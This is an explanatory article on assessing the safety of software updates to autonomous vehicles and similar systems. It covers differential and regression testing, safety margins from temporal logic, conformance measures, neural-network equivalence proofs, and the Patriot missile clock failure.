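# Judging the safety of software changes in autonomous systems when small behavioural differences matter

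## Software updates and behavioural differences in autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine that turns sensor data into physical action without a person directing each step, such as a driverless car, an aircraft's flight-control computer or a warehouse robot. Developers keep updating the software after these machines enter service to fix faults, add abilities or prepare them for new places. An update can also slightly change what a machine does in situations the developers did not mean to affect. Safety assessors have to decide how much attention these small differences deserve.

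Developers might retrain a driverless taxi for a new city and find that the new software scores higher on average across all their tests than the software now on the road. But the new software might also start to brake a fifth of a second later for pedestrians who step out from between parked vans. At 36 kilometres per hour, the taxi travels two metres in that time. The delay hardly matters if the taxi used to stop eight metres short of the pedestrian, but if it used to stop only one metre short, it now hits them. The average score does not distinguish between these cases.

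The case is invented, but its elements are common in practice. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company compares its driving in each new city with a proven baseline, refines the AI for local conditions where needed, and ships the result in regular software releases. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), developers usually adapt a model by recording human driving in the new city and fine-tuning the model (training it further) on those recordings. An average can rise while a particular skill declines. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared driving models before and after further training. One model, ReCogDrive-2B, rose from 0.863 to 0.905 on a standard driving score, while its lane-keeping score fell from 0.860 to 0.802. Another model, NoRD, improved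 on both, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable.

### From sensor data to action

Many driving systems divide the work among four modules. Perception finds and classifies objects around the car. Prediction estimates where they will move. Planning chooses a path and speed for the next few seconds, and control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, say this arrangement makes tasks clear and failures fairly easy to interpret, but they call the interfaces between modules brittle. Engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with planning, and information may reach the planner late or with detail missing.

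The alternative is an end-to-end system, which learns the whole process of turning sensor data into a driving plan. Many such systems still build an internal map or a list of objects, but Guan and colleagues count them as end-to-end because their developers train these stages together to improve the final driving.

Late braking could originate in any module. The detector may need one more camera frame before it reports a person, the predictor may forecast that the person will wait at the kerb, or the planner may allow a shorter gap. Improving one module can still make the whole system worse. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system in which one model estimates distances from a pair of cameras and two others use those estimates to find cars and pedestrians. Changing the distance model's training objective reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. But when they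 retrained both detectors on the better estimates, precision in detecting cars fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100. Precision in detecting pedestrians fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with one detector design and barely changed with another.

The result for cars arose because the new objective made estimates more accurate for near objects but less accurate for far ones, and most cars are far away. Wu and colleagues also construct cases in which two models make opposite errors that cancel, so correcting one error exposes the other. Real systems have many places where models can depend on each other's errors in this way. According to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), Baidu's driving system Apollo combined 18 machine-learning models. An end-to-end network has fewer hand-made interfaces, but it uses the same parameters in every situation, so training on examples from a new city's junctions can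 change its response to a pedestrian elsewhere.

### What developers change

A code edit changes instructions, and an engineer can at least read the altered lines and trace what depends on them. Even so, NASA's *SWE-191*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, warns that repaired code often contains new errors. A parameter change alters a number that the code uses, such as the distance at which braking begins, and leaves the code itself unchanged.

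Retraining also changes numbers, but it changes thousands or millions of them, and no engineer chooses each one. Retraining even a small part of a model can greatly change its behaviour. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) retrained 5% of the parameters of a lane-keeping model in *LaWanle*, and the share of simulated junction turns it completed rose from 19% to 76%.

A new sensor or processor can alter behaviour even when the driving software stays the same, because the data look different or arrive at different times. NASA notes that even minor changes can affect a system running close to its capacity limits. Waymo treats a new vehicle as needing fresh validation. Quartz (2026) reports that the company began driving its Hyundai cars with a specialist on board before any move to driverless operation.

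Unlike the other kinds of change, a new operating area can leave the machine itself unchanged. Wang and colleagues ran a driving model trained on Boston data in simulated Singapore, where traffic drives on the other side of the road. It reached its goal in 42% of cases, and in over 90% after they adapted it with the local map. Comparing software versions would not have revealed the unadapted model's problem, because there was only one version. Several kinds of change often happen together. For Denver, Quartz describes a different vehicle, a new generation of the driving system and winter training runs, so an engineer who finds a difference there has several possible causes to consider.

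### Comparing two versions

A *behavioural difference* is any difference in what two software versions do in the same situation. The *reference version* is the software already assessed or in service, and the *updated version* is the changed software that would replace it. A *regression* is a behavioural difference in which behaviour that was acceptable in the reference version is worse in the updated one. The taxi's later braking is a behavioural difference, but deciding whether it is a regression requires judgement.

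*Regression testing* means repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. *Differential testing* runs two versions on the same inputs and examines where their behaviour differs. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) fed the same generated programs to several compilers, which translate source code into code a machine can run, and treated disagreement as a possible bug. For a car, the shared input is a *scenario*, a specified traffic situation that a tester can run in simulation or on a track, such as a pedestrian stepping out at a given distance and speed.

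Either method needs a *test oracle*, the rule or source that says whether an observed behaviour is correct. Finding one is difficult, which is known as the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, lists an earlier version of the system as one source from which testers can derive an oracle. This is the obvious choice for updates, but it has limits. McKeeman points out that confirming an unchanged result serves no purpose unless the result was right to begin with, and that two programs can differ and both be correct. Such differences are normal in driving, where there is rarely one correct moment to brake.

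An explicit rule such as "no collision" does not rely on the old version, but both versions of the taxi would pass if they stopped in time, so the rule would miss the lost two metres. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, warn that a pass under a loose rule may be due to luck. They also question the assumption that a car which passes a hard test will pass easier ones of the same kind. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested were not consistent enough to support it. Passing the test with the most sudden pedestrian is therefore weak evidence that a car will pass with a slower one. Barr and colleagues observe that a person is the final oracle where no automatic rule is adequate.

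### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In *open-loop* testing, testers give a software version recorded inputs and compare its outputs, which do not affect later inputs. The documentation page *Process replay* describes such a test for the driver-assistance system openpilot. The test runs recorded stretches of driving through individual programs, including those for planning and control, and compares the results with a known good run.

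Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but the system's actions don't affect the recording. If the updated taxi brakes later than the recorded car did, the next image still shows the pedestrian at the recorded distance. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that these tests don't measure accumulating errors, interaction between road users, or recovery. In *closed-loop* testing, the system's action moves the car, in a simulator or on a road, and the next sensor data come from the car's new position.

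*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on a closed-loop benchmark and on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that rates short plans made from recorded driving. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90, although some methods changed order. The correlation was only 0.45 for the collision component of the open-loop score. Gao and colleagues found a much wider gap on turns. The plans of four leading models succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns, but the same models completed only 9–68% of turns in three closed-loop simulators, even under a more lenient rule.

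For updates, comparing a model with its own predecessor is more informative than comparing unrelated designs. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) took a planner standing in for one already deployed and retrained it in twelve separate runs. Six of the updated planners beat the original on open-loop error, but all twelve scored worse in closed loop. The two measures ranked the runs in a similar order but gave different results on whether six of the updates were better than the original. A release decision depends on that comparison, so a high correlation between the measures across unrelated designs is not enough to support one.

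Feedback can shrink a difference as well as enlarge it, and turning experiments by Gao and colleagues showed both effects. When cars started 25 metres before a junction with their heading off by 3 degrees, the driving models had corrected the error by the time the cars were 10 metres away. When the experimenters instead rotated a car by 4 degrees at the junction entry, toward the side on which its model was vulnerable, it failed between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise completed. Rotation toward the other side caused no failures, and shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. The size of a heading error alone therefore did not predict whether the car would correct it or leave the road.

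### Four meanings of "small"

People call a software difference small when the edit was small, the outputs are close, the difference rarely occurs, or its consequences are minor. Arguments about updates often switch between these meanings, but a difference that is small in one sense isn't necessarily small in any of the others.

A small edit can produce a large difference in output. In Wu and colleagues' system, changing the error measure that one model was trained to minimise lowered pedestrian detection by almost seven points.

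A small difference in output can have large consequences. Gao and colleagues took ten junction turns that one model had failed and rotated each of its plans to correct the car's heading error. The median rotation was 0.7 degrees, and seven of the ten turns then finished without incident. Rotations of the same size in random directions fixed none of the turns, which rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have worked.

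A behavioural difference can be rare but serious. In one *ContinualDrive* run, the average closed-loop score rose from 0.823 to 0.828 after the update. The original planner had passed 48 of the 56 scenarios included in that average. The updated planner passed two that the original had failed, but failed one that the original had passed. A planner failed a scenario if it caused an at-fault collision, left the road, drove the wrong way or made almost no progress. The new failure occurred in only one of the 56 scenarios, but three of these four kinds of failure are dangerous.

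Finally, a large difference in output can have small consequences. Zhu and colleagues smoothed a model's zigzagging plans, which removed 70–74% of the variation in heading but changed the driving score by less than 0.01. The controller that follows a plan can damp a zigzag before the simulated car drives it, and the scoring rules can give the same marks to different motions. Either effect could explain the small change in score, and Zhu and colleagues did not separate them. But a score is only a proxy for consequences. The same work compared pairs of plans in which one plan drove against the permitted direction for 8.8 metres on average. The scores within a pair differed by only about 0.00002 because the score gave no weight to direction. Dismissing a difference because the score barely changed therefore requires knowing what the score leaves out.

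### Three policies for small differences

A developer who finds the taxi braking later could follow one of three policies, each with some precedent in existing practice.

One policy is to investigate every difference. The openpilot test follows this policy. A changed output fails the test, and developers update the reference recordings only if they intended the change. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019) describes a similar aim at Google, where differential testing is meant to confirm that every difference in output is expected or explainable. Under this policy, someone has to explain the fifth-of-a-second difference before release, even if the taxi still stops with room to spare.

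Another approach is to investigate only differences above a size threshold. McKeeman did this by having his test programs print only a few significant digits, because he was not interested in rounding differences. The taxi's developer might ignore any change in braking time under a quarter of a second, in which case the late braking would not be examined.

The last policy is to judge each difference by its possible consequences, regardless of its size or whether anyone can explain it. NASA's guidance tends towards this policy. It generally allows less retesting for very minor code changes, but requires safety-critical code to go through the safety tests again even after a minor change. For the taxi, the decision depends on how much room the car had left before the update. The same two metres could be acceptable on a wide avenue but block the release on a street lined with parked vans.

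## Theory of when a small difference changes the outcome

Computer scientists have a formal measure of a car's safety margin, and a theorem that relates this margin to how large a difference in behaviour the car can tolerate without failing. A *run* is one execution of one software version in one scenario, recorded as a signal that gives the car's position, speed and other quantities at every moment.

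### The safety margin of a run

The *safety margin* of a run is how far the run stays from violating a safety requirement, in the units of that requirement. It is negative if the run violates the requirement. For "never touch the obstacle", the margin is the smallest gap between the car and the obstacle during the run, in metres.

Most requirements are more complicated. A car might have to slow below 10 km/h within two seconds of a pedestrian stepping out, then stay at least a metre away until the pedestrian has crossed. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for writing such requirements. It joins simple conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which can carry time limits.

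Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, showed how to compute a margin for any requirement written in one such language, Metric Temporal Logic. They start with two signals that both meet the same requirement: whenever the value falls below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. One signal barely meets it and fails with a little added noise, but a pass-or-fail verdict would not distinguish it from the other.

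Their exact measure is the *robustness degree*. It relies on a distance between two signals s and s′, which is the largest gap between them at any single moment:

ρ(s, s′) = sup over t of d(s(t), s′(t))

Here d is the distance between two values, and "sup" means roughly the maximum. The robustness degree of a passing run is its distance from the nearest failing signal. For a failing run, it is the negative of the distance to the nearest passing signal.

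Finding the nearest failing signal is usually impractical, because it means describing every signal that would fail. Fainekos and Pappas therefore give a *robustness estimate*, which a computer can work out from the run itself:

- A simple condition scores how deep inside the permitted region the current value lies, or minus its distance from the region if it lies outside.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
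- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

If a requirement mixes metres with kilometres per hour, engineers have to put both on a common scale, and their choice of scale affects which condition determines the margin.

The estimate is never larger in size than the true robustness degree, but it can be smaller. Suppose a vehicle's sideways position must always lie in one of two overlapping bands, from −1 to 2 metres or from −2 to 1. A vehicle at 0 could move almost two metres either way and still comply, because the bands together cover −2 to 2. The estimate is only one metre, because the calculation scores each band separately and the nearer edge of each is one metre away. For passing runs, Fainekos and Pappas prove that the estimate is exact if the requirement uses only "and"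 and "always", as "never touch the obstacle" does. If the estimate for a passing run is too low, assessors may examine a harmless difference, but they will not dismiss a harmful one.

### When a second run must also pass

The central result is that a run with a nonzero estimate gets the same verdict as every other run whose distance from it is smaller than the estimate's absolute value. For example, if the reference version passes with a margin of two metres, and the updated version's position never differs from the reference version's by more than 1.9 metres, the updated version passes too. Likewise, if a run fails by two metres, a change that moves the car by less than two metres cannot make it pass.

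The guarantee holds only if both runs cover the same period and the distance between them is measured in the same quantities as the margin. Comparing steering commands therefore cannot by itself show whether a requirement about position is met. The engineer also needs to know what happens between recorded moments. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres between entries in a log that stores its position ten times a second. Fainekos and Pappas show that sampled data are sufficient if the signal cannot change by more than the computed margin between samples and the samples are frequent enough for the requirement's time limits.

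A difference larger than the margin does not necessarily cause a failure. A car that brakes earlier may stop three metres short of where the old version stopped, and be safer as a result. An assessor can therefore use the margin to identify which differences are harmless for a given requirement, and then examine the others more closely.

For some requirements, the difference between two runs must be multiplied by a factor to bound the difference in their margins. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that a requirement's margin is Lipschitz continuous if all its simple conditions are. The margin can then change by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between runs. For example, a car may be required to keep the gap ahead at least as long as its braking distance. If its brakes slow it at 7 m/s², each extra metre per second of speed adds up to two metres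 to the braking distance at speeds up to 50 km/h. Two runs with identical gaps but speeds half a metre per second apart can therefore differ by a metre in margin. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, has no such fixed multiple, because a tiny change in closing speed can alter the time by any amount when the closing speed is near zero.

A single distance can also be too crude, because a car can usually be a metre further along its lane safely, but not a metre further to the side. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) instead uses a set of permitted deviations, and derives a lower bound on the margin of any run whose deviation from a planned run stays within that set. Such a set could allow more deviation along the lane than to the side.

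For updates, the theorem supports a size threshold, but only one that varies with the scenario. A fixed cut-off, such as the quarter-second in the taxi example, has no general justification. (Engineers also use margins to choose which tests to repeat first after a change.)

### A car braking for an obstacle

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when an obstacle appears ahead. The car covers 13.9 metres for each second of delay before it brakes, then needs another 13.8 metres to stop if it decelerates at 7 m/s².

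| Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Obstacle at 25 m | Obstacle at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 24.9 m | Stops 0.1 m short | Stops 15.1 m short |
| 0.9 s | 26.3 m | Hits at about 15 km/h | Stops 13.7 m short |
| 1.0 s | 27.7 m | Hits at about 22 km/h | Stops 12.3 m short |

Suppose the reference version has a delay of 0.8 seconds and the updated version has a delay of 0.9. The later braking moves the stopping point by 1.4 metres in both scenarios. With the obstacle at 40 metres, the reference version has a margin of 15.1 metres, so the theorem guarantees that the updated version also stops in time. With the obstacle at 25 metres, the margin is only 0.1 metres, which allows at most 8 milliseconds of extra delay. The guarantee does not apply, and in this case the updated version hits the obstacle.

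The two runs also separate slowly. When the second car begins to brake, it is only 3.5 centimetres ahead of where the first car was at that moment. But it is travelling 0.7 metres per second faster, and this difference in speed lasts until the first car stops. A test that ended half a second after braking began would record less than a third of the final gap between the cars' positions.

Impact speed rises steeply just past the boundary. A car that brakes at a constant deceleration a and needs x more metres than it has hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2ax). A car that is one centimetre short hits at 1.3 km/h, one that is ten centimetres short hits at 4.3 km/h, and one that is a metre short hits at 13.5 km/h. The curve then flattens, and a car must be four metres short to hit at 27 km/h. The rise is steep at first because steady braking removes the same amount of speed every second, and a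 slow car covers little ground in a second. A stopping car therefore loses much of its speed in the last few metres, and if an obstacle blocks those metres, the car hits it before losing that speed.

How sharply the outcome changes depends on what one measures. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, and therefore in direct proportion to the extra distance the vehicle needed to stop. By that measure, harm increases steadily from zero. But a no-contact requirement changes from satisfied to violated at a single point, and for a pedestrian the difference between a stop and even a slow collision can be serious.

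### Differences in timing and value

Comparing runs moment by moment can exaggerate a difference in timing. Between 0.8 and 0.9 seconds, one car is braking at 7 m/s² and the other is not braking. The largest difference between their braking signals is therefore 7 m/s², the same as if the other car had never braked.

*Conformance* is a measure of how closely two systems behave when they receive the same inputs. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) defines a version with two tolerances, τ for time and ε for value. Two runs are close if every recorded point in each has a partner in the other less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value. If the system switches between modes, such as gears, the partner must also come after the same number of switches. Two systems conform if their runs are close for every permitted starting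 condition and input, over a stated test duration.

With τ slightly above 0.1 seconds, the two cars' braking signals conform however small ε is, because they are the same signal shifted in time. A car that never brakes would not conform to either unless ε were above 7 m/s². This definition therefore distinguishes late braking from missing braking. Late braking that conforms may still be unsafe, because the cars' final positions differ by 1.4 metres and no shift in time removes that difference.

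Abbas and colleagues test whether two systems conform by running them side by side while an optimiser searches for inputs that make their outputs diverge. If it finds a pair of runs outside the tolerances, the systems do not conform. If it finds none, the evidence that they conform is only probabilistic, because the optimiser cannot try every input. The optimiser can also search for the smallest tolerances that the two systems satisfy. There is usually no single smallest set, because allowing a larger difference in timing often reduces the difference in value, so the designer has to decide how to balance them.

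Conformance is useful in a safety assessment mainly if it allows conclusions about requirements. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, proved that it does for a distance that stretches and compresses the timeline of one run to match another, while keeping events in order. The distance is the greatest shift in time or the greatest remaining mismatch in value, whichever is larger, using the stretching that makes this result smallest. If one run meets a requirement, any run less than δ away meets a relaxed version of it. Limits on values loosen by an amount that depends on δ, and a time window grows by 2δ at each end, because both the triggering event and the response may have moved.

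For example, if the reference version always responds to a pedestrian within 1.0 second and the updated version is within 0.1 of it on a suitable scale, the updated version responds within 1.2 seconds. Whether 1.2 seconds is acceptable depends on how much slack the original limit contained. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* gives similar rules for turning a requirement that one system meets into one that a system derived from it will meet.

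Deshmukh and colleagues also found a case in which the relaxation mattered. They compared two models of a control system that differed only in the numerical method used to solve their equations. The outputs differed enough to violate a requirement on settling time, the time a controlled quantity takes to come to rest near its target, even though an engineer might regard the choice of method as a technical detail.

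### A decision that switches at a threshold

In the braking example, a slightly longer delay produces a slightly longer stopping distance. But many driving decisions are choices between distinct actions. At a junction, a car either goes or yields, and a tiny difference in one estimate can change which it does.

Suppose a car is waiting to cross a main road and needs 4.0 seconds to clear the path of oncoming traffic. Both versions of its software start the crossing if they estimate that the next vehicle is at least 4.1 seconds away. That vehicle is 54.5 metres away and approaching at 50 km/h, so it will arrive in 3.9 seconds. The reference version estimates the vehicle's speed correctly and waits. The updated version estimates the speed 5% too low, calculates an arrival time of 4.13 seconds, and starts the crossing. Unless the other driver brakes, the car will still be in the way when the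 vehicle arrives.

With the same 5% error and a vehicle 100 metres away, both versions would go and clear the road safely. At 30 metres, both would yield. The error changes the decision only when the vehicle is between about 54 and 57 metres away. This doesn't contradict the margin theorem, because the theorem concerns the distance between runs, and the runs are metres apart once one car has gone and the other has waited. The example shows that a small difference inside the software doesn't always lead to a small difference on the road.

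Scenarios near a threshold therefore deserve extra tests. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) built a test method around the switch from approaching a junction cautiously to trying to cross it. They chose positions and speeds at which a safe manoeuvre exists but with little margin, so any collision is the autopilot's fault. They found accidents, software failures and traffic violations in four open autopilots. The accidents happened mainly because the autopilot overestimated what the vehicle could do when switching from caution to crossing. They argue that random simulation would rarely produce such test situations.

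The same group applied the method to four autopilots in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025). They first measured how far each car travelled while braking, and how quickly it gained speed and covered distance while accelerating. They then calculated the hardest case the car could still handle, in which the arriving vehicle moves at the speed limit and a stationary vehicle blocks the road just beyond the junction. They treated traffic lights similarly, since a car that crosses must enter before the light turns red and leave before the cross street's light turns green. All four autopilots had safety problems, including accidents and departures from the road.

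Neither study compared two versions of the same autopilot. Both focused on situations near the switch, so they show that dangerous faults occur there, but not whether such faults are more common there than elsewhere.

### An error that accumulates

Some differences are harmless at any one moment but add up. Suppose an update makes a car drift sideways by one centimetre more each second than it did before. How far the car ends up from its old path depends on how it responds to the drift. A simple model is

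new offset = (1 − k) × old offset + 1 cm

where k is the share of the offset that the car corrects each second. If k is 0.2, the offset levels off at five centimetres. If k is zero, the offset grows by a centimetre every second. If k is −0.05, the car's own reactions make the offset worse, as can happen when an unfamiliar position on the road leads a model to steer badly.

| Response to the drift | Offset after 20 seconds | Offset after 60 seconds |
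|---|---|---|
| Corrects 20% each second | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| No correction | 20 cm | 60 cm |
| Adds 5% each second | 33 cm | 3.5 m |

After 20 seconds, all three offsets could still look minor, but after a minute the last car has left its lane. The length of a test can therefore determine whether a difference appears serious, which is why Abbas and colleagues include a test duration in their definition of conformance.

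An update can also weaken the correction without adding any new drift. In the model, halving k from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the final offset to ten centimetres. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the driving models that corrected a 3-degree heading error before reaching a junction had a strong correction of this kind. Software that counts time or estimates position from the system's own speed may have no reference to correct against. The error then grows for as long as the system runs, as it did with the clock of the Patriot missile-defence system.

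### A slight bias across a fleet

A difference can also be too rare to matter for one vehicle and still matter for a fleet. Suppose that once every million kilometres, on average, a car braking from 50 km/h stops with less than 1.4 metres to spare. A car that drives 50,000 kilometres a year would have such a near miss about once every 20 years, and a fleet of 2,000 would have about 100 a year. An update that delays braking by 0.1 seconds would turn all of them into collisions, but a year of test driving in one car would have only about a 5% chance of including a situation where the delay caused a collision.

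The bias adds collisions because every car brakes late, with no early braking to offset it. Suppose instead that each car brakes 0.1 seconds early half the time and 0.1 seconds late half the time. Late braking turns about 50 of the near misses into collisions, but early braking prevents some collisions in which the car needed up to 1.4 metres more to stop. If such collisions are as common as the near misses, the two effects roughly cancel.

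These figures are invented, but the relationship is general. For a small shift in margin, the number of extra failures is roughly the shift multiplied by the number of encounters per metre of margin near zero. Engineers can calculate the shift from physics or measure it in simulation. They need data from actual driving to find the number of encounters near zero margin, because it depends on the roads, the traffic and how the fleet drives.

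### Bounding differences by proof

For some software, engineers can prove a limit on how much two versions differ for any input in a defined range, whereas testing checks only particular runs.

In regression verification of ordinary code, a verifier can combine the old and new versions into a single program that feeds them the same inputs, then try to prove that their outputs never differ. If a function is unchanged, the verifier can skip its details and assume only that equal inputs give equal outputs, so the work depends more on the size of the edit than on the size of the program. If developers intend to change the behaviour, they can limit the proof to situations the change should not affect. For a new rule about driving in rain, they would try to prove that the two versions behave identically whenever the rain signal is off.

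Even a simple rewrite can complicate a proof of equivalence. A developer might replace the stopping-distance formula v²/14 + 0.8v with v × (v/14 + 0.8). The two formulas are algebraically equal, but a computer rounds intermediate results, so they may produce slightly different numbers. The proof then has to allow a tolerance, and near a go-or-yield threshold, a difference within that tolerance can still change the decision. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so verifiers sometimes fail to reach an answer, especially when the code contains complicated loops.

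Retrained neural networks have no edited lines of code to inspect. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that it is hard to specify what a network should do, but comparatively easy to specify that a new network should behave like the old one. One such specification, *ε-equivalence*, requires the two networks' outputs to differ by at most ε for every input in a chosen region. Another, *top-1 equivalence*, requires both networks to rank the same answer first, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist".

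*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) presented an early tool for this task, designed for two networks with the same structure but different weights. Earlier verifiers analysed one network at a time and did not use the fact that both receive the same input. Suppose one network calculates 2.1x and the other 2x, with x between −1 and 1. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.1. But a verifier that calculates their ranges separately gets −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, and has to allow for a difference of up to 4.1. Paulsen and colleagues found that existing tools could not even prove that a network was equal to itself. One ran for several hours before timing out, while ReluDiff took less than a second.

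ReluDiff follows both networks layer by layer and calculates limits on the difference between matching neurons. If the final limit is too loose, it looks for a counterexample, then divides the input region into smaller parts and tries again. It can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. In tests on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and human activity recognition, it proved 745 of 842 properties. No other tool in the comparison proved more than 413.

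Teuber and colleagues later built VeryDiff, which tracks the difference with geometric shapes called zonotopes. On ε-equivalence, it was typically more than ten times as fast as rival tools in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5 times as fast in the other. Its method did not help with top-1 equivalence, and they attribute this to a basic limitation of reasoning about differences. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose each score changes by less than ε. The top answer is then certain to stay the same only if it led by at least 2ε in the old network. Guaranteeing the same top answer therefore requires knowing the old network's lead as well as a limit on the difference, just as judging a difference in stopping distance requires knowing the old margin.

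Their alternative is a form of equivalence that uses the network's confidence in its answers. It can cover large parts of the input space, whereas earlier proofs often covered only small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs. However, the guarantee depends on the network's confidence, which can be high even when its answer is wrong.

The networks in these benchmarks are far smaller than those that drive cars. The standard ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters, whereas a driving model such as ReCogDrive-2B has about two billion parameters. The digit networks take images of 784 pixels, while a single car camera produces images of a million pixels or more. Scaling up is hard in theory as well as in practice. Teuber and colleagues prove that checking top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, as others had shown for ε-equivalence, so no known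 algorithm handles every case in time that grows only polynomially with network size. Current tools are therefore better suited to a small controller with a few numerical inputs than to an end-to-end driving system.

A successful proof also covers only the network's output, so engineers still have to work out how a change in output affects the car. Suppose they prove that a new braking network never differs from the old one by more than 0.1 m/s². In the earlier example, braking at 6.9 instead of 7 m/s² adds 0.2 metres to the stopping distance. A car that would have stopped 0.1 metres short of the obstacle would instead hit it at about 4 km/h.

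### Frequency and unwritten requirements

The theory can establish that a small difference could change the outcome, but not how often it will. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) comes closest, with a version of conformance for systems with random behaviour. Two systems conform if they stay within a given distance of each other with a given probability. The paper proves that if one system keeps a safety margin with a known probability, a smaller margin holds for the other with a lower probability. Suppose the reference version has a margin of at least two metres in 99% of runs, and the updated version stays within 1.5 metres of it in 95% of paired runs. The updated version then has a margin of at least half a metre in at least 94% of runs.

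Engineers can estimate the distance by running both versions repeatedly and ranking the differences between pairs of runs. With a simple simulated vehicle and a 95% target, Qin and colleagues obtained a limit of 0.78 from 50 pairs and 0.71 from 3,000. On new runs, the first limit held 98.7% of the time and the second 95.2%, so the smaller sample gave a looser limit than necessary.

The method needs many more runs to cover rare events. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 pairs of runs, but a guarantee that fails only once in a million needs at least 999,999 pairs. The probability also applies only to the mix of situations from which the engineers drew their tests. If pedestrians step out from between vans ten times as often in the simulator as on a real street, or a tenth as often, the probability applies only to the simulator.

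The margin theorem also applies only to requirements that someone has written down. People expect drivers to do many things that have no agreed formula, such as leaving a nervous cyclist more room or not creeping towards people on a crossing. An updated car could pass every cyclist 30 centimetres closer than before and still satisfy a written minimum distance, so its margin would shrink but the verdict would not change.

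Abbas and colleagues give this as a reason to compare versions even when both meet the specification. Much of a complex system's behaviour is unspecified, some requirements exist only in plain-language test plans, and it may not be possible to fully check a component from another company. A comparison would detect the 30-centimetre difference without any rule about cyclists. But like any test oracle taken from an earlier version, it would miss the problem if the old version already passed cyclists too closely.

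## Accidents in which small sensor, timing or logic differences mattered

Investigators have found accidents in which a small difference changed the outcome. Engineers had changed the software before the failures of the Patriot missile-defence system in 1991, the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and the Airbus A320 in 2025. In each case, running the old and new software side by side might have revealed the danger, but only under particular test conditions. Three other accidents involved small faults, delays or overlooked limits but no known harmful update, so this comparison would have revealed little.

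### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to an error in how the battery's computer converted time.

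After its radar detects a target, the Patriot calculates where the target should appear next and looks only inside that area, called the range gate. The calculation uses the target's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the software multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short, so the stored value was too low by about one part in a million.

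The converted time therefore fell further behind the longer the battery ran:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in converted time | Shift in range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours, the target lay outside the gate and the system could not track it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. (These distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

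This explanation is incomplete. Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that tracking should depend on the time between two radar pulses, not on the clock reading itself. If both readings are a third of a second behind, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error.

According to Skeel, an earlier software update had stopped the timing errors from cancelling out. Engineers modified the Patriot's software several times to handle fast ballistic missiles, and one update added a more accurate routine for converting time. The program converted time in about half a dozen places, but the engineers did not insert the new routine in all of them. The software could then subtract a time converted by the old routine from one converted by the new routine.

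The effect is easy to calculate for two pulses exactly one second apart, after 100 hours of running:

| Conversion for earlier pulse | Conversion for later pulse | Calculated interval | Position error at 2,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.999999 s | 2 mm |
| New | New | 1.000000 s | Negligible |
| Old | New | 1.3433 s | 687 m |

Either the old or the new conversion was good enough for tracking if the software used it throughout. The software became unsafe because a few missing calls to a subroutine left it using a mixture of the two. Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem in models whose errors cancel.

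The evidence for the partial update is weaker than that for the clock error. GAO's investigators examined the relevant machine instructions and checked the Army's correction, but they do not mention a mixture of conversions. Skeel attributes his explanation to "further inquiries" and does not name his source. The two accounts agree on the size of the error and how it grew, but only Skeel's explains why the error did not cancel.

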